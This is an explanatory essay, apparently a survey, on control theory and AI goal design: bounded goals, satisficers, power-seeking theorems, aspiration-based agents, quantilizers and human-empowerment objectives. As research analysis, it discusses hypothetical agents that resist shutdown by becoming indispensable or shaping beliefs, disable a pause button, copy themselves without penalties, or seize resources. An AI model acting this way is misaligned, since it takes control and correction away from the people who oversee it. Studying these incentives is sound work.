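The optimal regulator in this example fails if the actuator is 1 per cent too strong. Larger values of *q* and *σ* can make the margin arbitrarily small. Many LQG regulators are much more robust, but designers have to check, because a regulator that is optimal for the model may fail on a slightly different plant.

The other limit is older. Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories published it in 1945. Let *S*(*ω*) be the factor by which feedback multiplies the error at frequency *ω*, so that a value of 0.1 means a tenfold reduction. If the plant is stable by itself and the loop's response falls off quickly enough at high frequencies, as it does in nearly all real machines, then

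∫ ln *S*(*ω*) d*ω* = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero up.

Any reduction at some frequencies must be accompanied by amplification at others. Stein later compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt but not get rid of it.

How much the regulator amplifies errors at other frequencies depends on the range over which the machine can respond. Suppose a regulator cuts errors to a tenth at all frequencies up to 1 radian per second, and the machine can respond at frequencies up to 10. If the amplification is spread evenly over the rest of that band, errors there grow by about 29 per cent. If the machine can respond only up to 2, they grow tenfold. For an unstable plant, the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of its errors, so a single growth rate of 1 per second would raise the amplification in the first case from 29 to 83 per cent.

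Accepting a wider target range reduces how much the regulator amplifies other errors. A regulator that only has to halve the slow errors amplifies the others by about 8 per cent in the same band. A learning regulator faces the same trade-off, because once its gains settle it is an ordinary linear loop to which Bode's integral applies.

### An AI that learns while it acts

An AI system that holds a quantity at a setpoint and adjusts its own behaviour based on its errors is an adaptive controller, whatever its internal method. Suppose an agent keeps a website's response time at 200 milliseconds by adding and removing servers, and uses each error to learn how strongly to react. Its developers prove that it is stable when servers start within a second. If the company later moves to servers that take four minutes to start, the agent will measure slow responses, add servers, measure no improvement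 and learn to add even more. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover the new servers, because a stability guarantee holds only for the class of systems it assumes.

For the roll controller, that class included only plants whose direction of effect and order were known. Later guarantees also require bounds on disturbances or on how fast commands change. An agent that deals with customers, markets or other AI agents will rarely know this much about its plant, which may also change in response to the agent. None of the proofs above covers a large neural network that retrains itself in such surroundings.

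Good regulation also hides faults. X-15 pilots generally did not notice when electronic components failed in flight, partly because the gain changer compensated. Some were uneasy that it also masked the small trim changes they normally relied on to know that the landing gear had moved. People who monitor only the regulated quantity can miss problems in the same way. In the ripple example, by the time the gain *k*ᵧ has risen to 5, the output ripple has grown only from 0.53 to 0.71 and the average is still on target. An alarm set to go off when the gain reaches 5 would leave about half a minute to switch the learning off.

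## Does a goal with limits stop an agent from seeking power and resources?

A badly tuned regulator does harm by failing at its job, but a capable one could also do harm if the best way to keep its quantity in range is to take over whatever might disturb it. Roland Pihlakas, who builds tests of AI systems based on ideas from biology and economics, argued in 2025 that goals with limits make this much less likely.

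Pihlakas starts from the fact that an organism needs food, water, warmth, rest and company, and that too much of any of them is harmful in itself. An AI built on the same plan would have several targets to meet together. If *x*ᵢ is the present value of one quantity and *t*ᵢ its target, a simple score is

−[(*x*₁ − *t*₁)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *t*ₙ)²].

Because deviations are squared, the agent loses 4 points for four deviations of 1 but 16 points for a single deviation of 4. It therefore does best by attending to whichever quantity is furthest from its target, and it loses points if it pushes any quantity too far. Once every quantity is on target, the agent has nothing left to gain and can stop acting. Pihlakas considers limits of this kind necessary for safety but not sufficient.

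The argument is clearly right about excess resources. If the factory machine that takes a town's electricity to maximize its output had an output target instead, it would have no use for more power than it needed to meet the target.

Limits can also make gambles unattractive. Suppose an agent with 100 paperclips could try to seize a second factory. If it succeeds, it will have a million paperclips, and if it fails, people will shut it down and take its paperclips. An agent whose score is the number of paperclips should try if its chance of success is better than 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the agent scores 1 for ending with 99 to 101 paperclips and 0 otherwise, and already has a 99 per cent chance of scoring 1. It has at most 0.01 to gain and 0.99 to lose, so it should try only if it is more than 99 per cent sure of success. This strongly restrains an agent that people could probably defeat,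 but only weakly restrains one that is nearly certain to win or whose present prospects are poor.

The squared score lacks this protection because it has a maximum but no minimum. A 1 per cent chance that some quantity ends up 100 units off target lowers the average score by 100 points. To remove that chance, the agent would accept a guaranteed deviation of almost 10 units in another quantity.

### The last one per cent

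The agent that needs 99 to 101 paperclips has finished its work and has a 0.99 chance of success. It may have miscounted, or somebody may take a few paperclips before the final count. If each further check or safeguard halves the remaining chance of failure, and acting doesn't lower the agent's score, the agent never stops, because every safeguard raises its expected score a little. It can recount the paperclips, then install cameras, hire guards or buy the building.

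The table shows what happens if each check costs 0.001 points.

| Further checks | Chance of success | Gain from the last check | Expected score after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.994 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.9955 |
| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.00125 | 0.99575 |
| 4 | 0.999375 | 0.000625 | 0.995375 |

The agent stops after three checks because the fourth would gain less than the penalty for making it. Even with a penalty of only a millionth of a point per check, the agent would stop after thirteen.

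But the penalty is for the agent's effort, not for the harm it does to others, so an easy but harmful action still gets only a small penalty. A reader of Pihlakas's essay gave the example of an agent that is penalized slightly for every action. It could rent a server and run a copy of itself with the penalties removed. If setting up the copy carries a penalty of 0.001 and the copy then makes success almost certain, the expected score is about 0.999. This is higher than the agent can get with any number of its own checks, so it would create a copy that has no reason to limit its effort.

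Pihlakas replied that making the copy is not really free, that the first agent remains accountable for what the copy does, and that a properly built copy would respect all the first agent's targets. These are sensible requirements for a designer, but they restrain the agent only if its score includes them, and the example assumes it does not.

Pihlakas's other answer is diminishing returns. Each extra layer of wall around the paperclips protects them less than the one before, so at some point the agent should turn to a neglected target instead. This works only while there is a neglected target. When every other quantity is in range, the agent gives up nothing by adding another layer, yet this is the state in which Pihlakas expects it to rest. A direct penalty on action would give the agent a reason to stop adding layers in that state, which competition between targets does not provide.

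Pihlakas also pointed out that a customer who asks for 100 paperclips seldom wants the number to stay at 100. The customer will collect them, after which the agent has no reason to guard anything.

### Keeping a quantity in range for years

Many of the goals in Ashby's theory never end. A body has to keep its temperature in range every day, and an agent that runs a power grid has to do the same with the grid's frequency.

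The value of a safeguard depends on the length of the job. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that something pushes the quantity out of range, and that a safeguard would halve this chance. For a job that lasts one day, the safeguard raises the chance of success by 0.0005, which doesn't justify a penalty of 0.001. For a job that lasts a year, it raises the chance of success from 69 to 83 per cent, so the agent should be willing to accept a penalty over a hundred times as large.

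Under Ashby's law of requisite variety, a regulator needs enough different responses to counter the disturbances it faces. When an agent's present means are not enough, it could add responses by acquiring money, computers and permissions, or reduce disturbances by keeping people away from the controls. Resources and power are then useful to it even if its target is modest.

If the quantity would leave its range when the agent stops running, the agent also has a reason to keep running. Ashby defined essential variables by their link to survival. An AI's target need not concern its own survival, but it often gives the AI the same reason to keep running. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an early shutdown lowers the expected result for any goal that requires some period of operation. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow had found no general bias toward self-preservation among agents with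 randomly chosen desires. Clark replies that no such bias is needed, because the goal itself requires the agent to keep running.

Clark's argument assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. An agent that is unsure of its goal may prefer to leave people in charge, though this doesn't settle whether it would accept a new setpoint. The incentive also disappears if something else would do the job equally well. For example, an agent that cares only about a room's temperature has no reason to resist replacement by a better thermostat.

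Pihlakas's remedy of giving an agent several targets may still leave it with an incentive to avoid being switched off. Clark argues that if one target is human welfare, the agent can't remove the people who might switch it off, but it can make them less likely to do so, for instance by becoming indispensable or by influencing what they believe. Neither necessarily lowers anyone's welfare as the agent measures it. Clark concedes that the argument shows an incentive exists but not how strong it is, so it doesn't predict what any given agent will do.

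### A setpoint as something to maximize

Reinforcement learning trains agents to collect as much reward as possible. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proved that this can be the same as keeping a quantity steady. They wanted to explain how the brain's system for regulating the body works with its system for learning from reward.

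Their theory describes an animal's internal state *H* by a list of quantities *h*₁ to *h*_N, such as temperature and glucose, each with a setpoint *h*ᵢ*. The *drive* measures how far the state is from the setpoints:

*D*(*H*) = (|*h*₁* − *h*₁|ⁿ + … + |*h*_N* − *h*_N|ⁿ)^(1/*m*).

With *n* and *m* both equal to 2, this is ordinary distance. The reward for an action is the reduction in drive that it brings about:

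*r*ₜ = *D*(*H*ₜ) − *D*(*H*ₜ₊₁).

Food is therefore rewarding to a hungry animal and unpleasant to an overfull one. The animal discounts the future, so a reward *t* steps away counts with weight *γ*ᵗ, where *γ* is less than 1. Writing *D*ₜ for the drive at step *t*, the total is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *γ*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once, a step later, with a plus sign and slightly less weight. Collecting the terms gives

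total reward = *D*₀ − (1 − *γ*) × (*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

Because the starting drive *D*₀ is fixed and 1 − *γ* is positive, maximizing the total reward minimizes the discounted sum of deviations. Keramati and Gutkin prove this for paths that end at the setpoint. The same cancellation works for paths that never end, as long as the deviations stay bounded.

The table compares three ways for an animal that is 4 degrees too cold to reach its setpoint.

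| Deviation at each step | Discounted deviation, *γ* = 0.9 | Total reward, *γ* = 0.9 | Total reward, *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 4, 10, 0 | 10 | 3 | 4 |

Without discounting, the third path yields as much reward as the first, even though its 10-degree deviation would probably kill the animal. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount the future.

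An agent can't exploit this reward by leaving the setpoint and coming back, since it loses *d* points on the way out and regains only *γd* on the return. At the setpoint, the most it can earn from then on is zero. So the reward has the ceiling that Pihlakas wants, and an agent in an environment without disturbances would have no reason to do anything. But the agent is also a maximizer, and when disturbances can occur, it can still avoid losses by acting early.

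Animals do act before a disturbance arrives. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reinterpret, rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, each day for eight days. Their temperature dropped sharply on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over the following days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. A simulated agent trained on the drive-reduction reward learned to do the same. It could only warm itself or do nothing, so the simulation shows that the reward can teach prevention, but not how much an agent with more options would do to prevent disturbances. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* later applied the approach to eating, using agents that maximize discounted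 reward.

Small additions to such a reward can move the setpoint. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin gave their agent a bonus *T* for each portion of very tasty food, whether or not it was hungry. If the drive is the square of the deviation and each portion raises the internal state by *K*, the agent behaves exactly as if its setpoint were higher by *T*/(2*K*). With *K* = 1 and *T* = 4, it eats until it is about 2 units above its original setpoint. If a designer adds a bonus for each completed task to a setpoint reward, the bonus could shift the target in the same way.

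### Agents that settle for enough

If maximizing causes the trouble, one alternative is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any option whose expected score passes a threshold. Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that the danger remains if the agent can rewrite itself. A maximizer achieves at least as high an expected score as a satisficer using the same score, so if the task is complicated and rewriting is easy, becoming a maximizer is a simple way for the satisficer to pass its threshold.

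A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she is offered 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expected total would be 9, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

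Other commenters answered that Sally could choose a whole strategy at the start, including a commitment to refuse the 9, and would then not need to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this to mean that she would already be behaving as a maximizer. That is true in this game because only one strategy passes the threshold. When several do, the definition of a satisficer allows it to choose any of them, so it might do something harmless or something terrible. Armstrong's argument doesn't show that it must prefer the strategy that involves rewriting itself.

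Much also depends on what the threshold applies to. An agent that wants an expected total of at least 9 paperclips can accept a 1 per cent chance of 1,000, because the expected total is 10, although it will probably produce none. If the agent first caps the count at 9 and then takes the average, the gamble scores only 0.09 and the agent rejects it. But if it then picks whichever option has the highest capped average, it is a maximizer, and it again has a reason to raise its chance of making 9 paperclips from 99 to 100 per cent.

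Using several thresholds doesn't avoid the problem in principle, because they can be combined into one. If an agent must reach *N*₁ on one score and *N*₂ on another, one can define a single score as the smaller of the margins *U*₁ − *N*₁ and *U*₂ − *N*₂, and require it to be positive. The extra thresholds may still help in practice, as another commenter argued, because a plan that secures many of the things people care about is less likely to ruin the rest.

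### Counting goals

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, conclude that satisficers tend to seek power, and their argument doesn't involve self-rewriting. Their simplest example is the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The scores 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes that score at least 3. In the two assignments that give death a 0, it always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are both acceptable, so it survives half the time. It is therefore never more likely to die than to survive.

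The general result applies to ways of making decisions that are *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B. For example, A could be the outcomes where the agent dies and B those where it survives. A way of making decisions is retargetable from A to B if, whenever an assignment of scores to outcomes makes the agent favour A, swapping scores among the outcomes can produce *n* assignments that make it favour B, and no two starting assignments produce the same one. It follows by counting that, among all the rearrangements of any given set of scores, at least *n* times as many favour B as favour A. If survival leads to 500 times as many outcomes as death, *n* can be 500.

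Satisficers meet the condition under certain assumptions. The number of options must be finite, and the satisficer must choose among the acceptable ones with equal probability. B must contain *n* copies of A, each obtained by swapping outcomes, and the swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged. Under similar assumptions, the theorem also covers agents that choose the best option (maximizers), agents that choose the worst, and many agents in between.

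Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer in Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time, exactly as often as an agent that ignores the scores and picks one of the three outcomes at random. It survives this often because two of the three outcomes can be reached only by surviving, and it makes no special effort to stay alive. The word "tend" in the paper's title is easy to misread as implying such an effort.

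The count also includes goals that no designer would choose. Rearranging the scores for "99 to 101 paperclips" produces goals such as "exactly 3, 58 or 4,000 paperclips", but a person who sets a target range doesn't pick one of these goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to an earlier version of the theorem, arguing that an agent acts on its own values and not on rearrangements of them. The count becomes relevant if designers can't control which goal their training produces, but the theorem doesn't address whether they can.

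Thorstad also questions the earlier theorem's reliance on counting states. In that theorem, agents tend to avoid shutdown because it is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. One could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd, because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

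How a satisficer chooses among acceptable options also matters. If it picks the acceptable plan that changes the world least, its choice depends on more than expected scores, so the proof for satisficers no longer applies. Designers of agents with aspirations, which aim to meet a target and not exceed it, use this freedom to choose among acceptable options.

A result in Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is harder for a maximizer with a target range to avoid. Tarsney treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. Suppose one position lets an agent achieve everything that another does, and also shift the probabilities a little in any direction from there. An agent that maximizes expected score and has randomly generated goals will then choose the first position with probability 1. The reasoning also applies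 to a flat-topped score, because while the agent has any chance of missing its range, it can use the extra power to reduce that chance.

Tarsney cautions that this result often does not predict what an agent will choose, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option gives more power in the required sense. It is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Thorstad adds that an agent can find power useful without pursuing it regardless of the consequences. Money would help most people with their goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. This supports Pihlakas's case for having many targets, but only to the extent that the targets cover what a grab for power would damage.

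### A thermostat and a planner with its goal

Suppose the people in a room open a window every evening, and the temperature falls 2 degrees below the setpoint until they close it. A thermostat responds by running the furnace. It would do the same if the cold came from a storm or a hole in the wall, because it receives only a temperature and can only switch the furnace on or off.

An agent with the same setpoint that predicts the results of many possible actions and picks the best can trace the cold to the open window and to the people who open it. It could order a bigger furnace, lock the window or ask the people to close it, and it scores these options only by the temperatures they lead to. If locking the window scores best, the agent locks it, unless something else in the score or in its list of permitted actions prevents it.

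How far ahead it looks also matters. Suppose fitting the lock lets the room cool by an extra degree for one hour and then saves an average of 0.1 degrees in every later hour. With Keramati and Gutkin's kind of discounting, the lock is worth fitting if

0.1 × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) > 1.

With the setpoint at 20 °C, the left side is 0.9 when *γ* = 0.9 per hour, and the agent leaves the window alone. When *γ* = 0.99 per hour, the left side is 9.9, and the agent fits the lock.

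A thermostat is safe mainly because it has only two actions and doesn't plan. Giving a planning agent the same goal does not impose those restrictions, so a designer who wants them has to add them separately, by limiting what the agent can do, how far ahead it looks, or how many resources it may use to make sure it meets the goal.

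## Can an agent meet a target without maximizing anything?

An agent that maximizes its chance of ending up with 99 to 101 paperclips always has a reason to add another safeguard. If its goal is to make that chance 99 per cent, it has no reason to raise the chance further. SatisfIA, a project that the mathematician Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents with goals of the second kind, which it calls *aspirations*. An aspiration is a target value or interval for an expected result. For example, people might tell a powerful climate-managing AI to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering GDP, rather than give it a function of temperature and GDP to maximize. A satisficer still treats more as better but stops early, whereas an aspiration can rule out too much as well as too little.

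### Bracketing the target

The simplest design controls the expected value of one total, such as the number of apples a household robot brings home. The agent has a model of the task that gives the probability of every result of every action. Before it acts, it works backward from the end of the task and finds, for each state, the lowest and highest expected total that any course of action could achieve from there. These two numbers bound the state's *feasibility interval*. Each action has such an interval too. At every step the agent then does the following:

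1. It gives each action a target of its own, which is the point in the action's interval closest to the current target *E*.
2. It picks one action whose target *E*₁ is at or below *E*, and another whose target *E*₂ is at or above it.
3. It takes the second action with probability *p* = (*E* − *E*₁)/(*E*₂ − *E*₁), and otherwise the first.
4. When it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position in the new state's interval as the old target had in the action's interval.

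If the target is 5 and the two actions are worth 2 and 10, *p* is (5 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 3/8. The expected total is then 5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 10 = 5.

One of the project's examples illustrates the fourth step. A robot's target is 2.5 apples, and it can buy one or two packs of three at the market. The bus gets there in time with probability 2/3, so the interval of expected apples from taking the bus is 2 to 4, and the target is a quarter of the way along it. If the robot reaches the market, the interval becomes 3 to 6, and the robot moves its target to 3.75, again a quarter of the way along. It then buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. If the bus is late, it goes home with nothing. On average, it gets 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5 apples.

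The expected total provably equals the target if the model's probabilities are correct and the first target lies inside the starting state's feasibility interval. The proof also assumes a finite task in which the agent always sees the state and never returns to an earlier one. The mixing probability preserves the average when the agent chooses an action, and the rescaling preserves it when the world responds. With a wrong model, the agent misses the target, and nothing in the algorithm corrects the error. For example, if the bus arrives only half the time, the robot brings home 1.875 apples on average.

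The guarantee doesn't show that an agent is safe, because a much cruder method also provides it. An agent could toss one weighted coin at the start and then either maximize or minimize the total for the rest of the task. An AI asked to restore the pre-industrial temperature would then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the expected temperature equals the target. SatisfIA's algorithm is better only if it picks moderate actions in the second step.

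Even then, the agent doesn't avoid maximizing entirely, because it has to work out the maximizing and minimizing policies to find its intervals. When the target lies outside the interval of the action it takes, the action's own target is an endpoint of that interval, so from then on the agent behaves exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. Designers can replace the two extreme policies with more moderate ones, but the agent can then meet fewer targets.

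### An average is not a limit

In the first example, the agent gets 2 or 10 and never 5. This may not matter for apples, because a household that eats 21 a week and wants 5 in reserve can set each week's target to 21 + (5 − *x*), where *x* is the number left, and the misses will tend to cancel over the months. This is feedback, with the strengths and weaknesses of a proportional regulator. If a flaw in the model makes the robot bring home 10 per cent less than it aims for, the reserve settles at about 2.7 apples instead of 5.

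An acceptable average is not enough for blood glucose. If a patient is equally likely to get a treatment that leaves glucose at 40 or one that leaves it at 200, the average is 120, which is within Ashby's limits of 60 and 180, but both outcomes are outside them. Ashby's condition for survival applies at every moment of the path the patient actually follows, while an aspiration of this kind applies to the average over all possible paths. For example, once the robot on the bus reaches the market, it aims for 3.75 apples, more than its original target, to make up for the cases in which the bus would have been late.

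How the agent updates its target after each action affects how much its results vary. Suppose it can buy one apple or none on each of two days and has a target of 1. Under the rule above, the target stays at 1 after either first-day action, because both actions' intervals contain it, and the agent ends up with exactly one apple. If it instead rescaled the target to fit each action's interval, the target would become 0.5 after buying none and 1.5 after buying one, and the agent would toss a coin on both days. It would then finish with 0, 1 or 2 apples, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which still gives an average of 1.

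An *aspiration interval* replaces the single target with a range. If any expected total between 4 and 6 is acceptable, the agent with actions worth 2 and 10 can choose the action worth 10 with any probability from 1/4 to 1/2. This gives it more ways to succeed, but its actual total is still either 2 or 10, because the interval constrains only the expected total.

To limit the path, a designer has to change what the agent's total measures. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* that if the total is 1 when some event occurs and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the event's probability. If the state records whether the glucose has ever left its range, the event can be that it never has, and the aspiration can be a probability of at least 0.99. An aspiration of exactly 0.99 would be perverse, because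 an agent that could keep the patient safe for certain would have to cause a failure one time in a hundred. A probability of 1 is feasible only from inside the viability kernel.

With an aspiration of "at least 0.99", the agent starts out as a satisficer and doesn't need to keep adding safeguards once its plan is good enough. But if its ordinary means give only 0.95 and seizing the hospital's power supply would give 0.99, the aspiration is feasible, and the algorithm will meet it by seizing the power supply.

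### Several criteria at once

Most tasks involve several criteria. Dima and colleagues let the aspiration be any convex set (one without dents or holes) of expected totals for *d* criteria, and the agent never adds these totals into one score. For example, a request for ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than a euro each becomes the set of all combinations of apple count, orange count and cost in which the counts add up to 10 and the cost is at most 10 euros.

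The feasible combinations of two expected totals form a polygon, which may have many corners. Dima and colleagues use a triangle inside it, whose corners are the expected totals of three fixed reference policies. For three criteria they use a tetrahedron, and for *d* criteria a *simplex* with *d* + 1 corners. Each action in each state has its own simplex.

At each step, the agent picks one candidate action freely and one more toward each corner. It shifts a copy of the aspiration set into each candidate's simplex, and shrinks the copy if it doesn't fit. It then looks for probabilities of choosing each candidate that keep the average of the copies inside the original set and make the free candidate as likely as possible. After the action leads to a new state, the agent shifts and shrinks the set again to fit that state.

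Suppose a shopper's aspiration is to bring home 4 apples and 3 pears on average, and the three reference actions are to buy nothing, 12 apples or 9 pears. Choosing each with probability 1/3 would meet the aspiration but never produce a sensible basket. If the free candidate is a basket of 6 apples and 3 pears, the shopper can buy it with probability 2/3, buy nothing with probability 2/9, and buy 9 pears with probability 1/9. If the aspiration were a set that included this basket, the shopper could buy it every time.

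The method needs little computation relative to the size of the model. Preparing for a task takes time proportional to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Choosing an action then takes time proportional to the number of actions and, when the aspiration is itself a simplex, to at most the fourth power of *d*. Dima and colleagues could not prove how long it takes to find suitable reference policies, but in their simulations the number of attempts seemed to grow in proportion to *d*. The number of states is often the main obstacle because, as with viability kernels, it grows exponentially with the number of variables. Even a computation time proportional to the number of states can therefore be impractical. Dima and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could estimate the reference policies instead, but they report only preliminary experiments with one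 criterion.

### Using the freedom that is left

Many policies can meet a target, whereas usually only one or a few maximize a given score. In SatisfIA's approach, agents would use this freedom to prefer safer actions, according to criteria that don't depend on the details of human values. One criterion penalizes departures from a default policy, such as one learned from people who do similar work. Another, the *disordering potential*, measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world from a given state. If it could steer a predictable world into any of eight futures, the potential is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. An agent that avoids states with a high potential also avoids some kinds of power, including the power to do damage through a malfunction.

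One objection is that this brings optimization back in. A safety score can be as badly specified as any other score, and an agent that minimizes it will exploit the flaws. The project found a harmless example with a test agent that had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest or eat at most six a day. One criterion, meant to discourage extreme actions, kept the agent's targets near the middle of their feasibility intervals. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rested. A second criterion with the same purpose penalized large harvests directly. Under that criterion, the agent did nothing for four days and then had to harvest two, six and six. In both cases, the agent evaluated its actions only one step ahead.

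Dima and colleagues therefore advise against minimizing any safety score strictly. Their agent chooses candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to

e^(−*β* × *L*),

where *L* is an action's combined safety loss and *β* sets how strongly the loss counts. They argue that a random choice among adequate actions is unlikely to land on one that is special in a harmful way. That depends on harmful actions being rare, which is doubtful when most of the effective plans involve acquiring resources.

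The risk from randomness also accumulates over a long task. Suppose that at each step the agent chooses between a safe action with a loss of 0 and a dangerous one with a loss of 1. With *β* = 5, it takes the dangerous action only 0.67 per cent of the time, but the chance of taking it at least once in 100 steps is 49 per cent. With *β* = 10, the chance over 100 steps falls to about 0.5 per cent, but the agent is then close to minimizing the loss. Soft criteria suit harms that people can tolerate occasionally. For an irreversible harm that a designer can name in advance, a filter that forbids the action is better.

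### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits optimization differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, summarizes the design in its 2015 announcement *New paper*. A quantilizer starts from a *base distribution* *γ*, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted way of behaving, such as that of a person doing the same job. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random, in proportion to *γ*, from the top fraction *q*. With *q* = 1 it imitates the person, and as *q* approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over the actions the person might take.

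Concentrating the choice on a fraction *q* multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/*q*. If *c*(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *γ*(*a*) × *c*(*a*).

So the expected harm from a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. If a human trader has a one in a million chance of crashing the market, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in 10,000. The bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same bound achieves a higher expected utility. The essay *when to use quantilization* extends this result to a more general setting, where quantilization gives the best lower bound on true utility if whatever the agent's score leaves out can only make things worse.

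How much protection the bound gives depends on the base distribution. If people take a disastrous action 1 per cent of the time and it scores well, a 0.01-quantilizer may take it every time. MIRI also reports that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. The harms and benefits may cancel out for the person the agent imitates, but the quantilizer can keep most of the harm without the benefit.

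Repeated decisions are harder still. An AI might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. Under a base distribution of fair coin tosses, the chance of producing any particular dangerous program is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Quantilizing the whole sequence with *q* = 1/2 can at most double that chance, but the agent can't rank all possible sequences because their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Quantilizing each minute separately with the same *q* gives no protection, because doubling every 50 per cent chance makes the program certain. Aspirations avoid the need to rank whole sequences because the agent passes them on from step to step.

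Quantilizers have one advantage over satisficers. A satisficer may build a maximizer to reach its threshold, but people rarely build one in their work, so a quantilizer that imitates them rarely will. An aspiration-based agent lacks this protection unless its safety criteria provide it. However, Turner and Tadepalli extend their counting argument about power to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, and that argument doesn't directly apply to an agent that uses safety criteria to choose among adequate plans. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, also said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

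### From aspirations to human power

SatisfIA's web page lists about 15 part-time volunteers and says that the project is looking for funding. Its published results so far are proofs, algorithms and small simulations. Heitzig has meanwhile taken up a rather different idea. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to increase people's ability to achieve whatever goals they may have, without guessing which goals those are. If *V*(*g*) is the probability that a person would achieve goal *g* after choosing it, the person's power in bits is

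*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²,

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, because the square favours reliability.

The AI combines these numbers so that, if one person already has a choice between at least two options, no further gain to that person can make up for taking away someone else's last choice between two options. It then favours actions that lead to more human power over time, but does not always take the best one. With Heitzig and Potham's settings, if one action has half the long-term loss score of another, the AI is 32 times as likely to choose it. They chose this *soft maximization* partly because their measure may miss an important aspect of power, which full maximization could push to an extreme.

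Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from most of the squares. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, without knowing which square the person wanted to reach. The model assumes that people make more mistakes as they get more options, so maximizing power means offering a limited number of them, about 19 for one plausible level of human accuracy.

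SatisfIA began from the premise that no powerful AI should maximize any function of the state of the world. The new design does maximize one, though softly, and this brings back some of the problems with maximizers. Heitzig and Potham themselves conclude that the robot would generally disable a button that destroys it, because people lose power when they lose its help. If it rated its help highly enough, it might also disable its pause button. It might give people false beliefs about one another when that helped them achieve more. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to break the design. A grid world with one person in it can't show how often such behaviour would occur.

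Heitzig and Potham (2026) have since derived much of the measure from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, leaving large-scale estimation and tests to a companion paper. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) reinterprets the measure as a score for how credible a person's success would be, taking one hypothetical goal at a time.

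A designer who preferred limits could try to treat human power as an essential variable with a minimum level, and make "nobody falls below this level" one criterion in an aspiration. The two designs can't yet be combined, because Dima and colleagues' algorithm needs criteria whose values are fixed before the agent chooses a policy, and a person's power depends on what the agent will do next.

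## What do AI systems do when they are meant to keep a quantity in range?

Agents with aspirations exist mainly in proofs and small simulations, but AI developers already hold quantities at setpoints while they train ordinary models. The regulator is a few lines of code, and the plant is the model in training. Other researchers have given language models a written description of a quantity and its target and had the models regulate it, with more mixed results.

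### Holding a language model near its starting point

To train a language model on human judgments, developers can collect people's choices between texts, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted score. The predictions are reliable only for text similar to what people judged. For this reason Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

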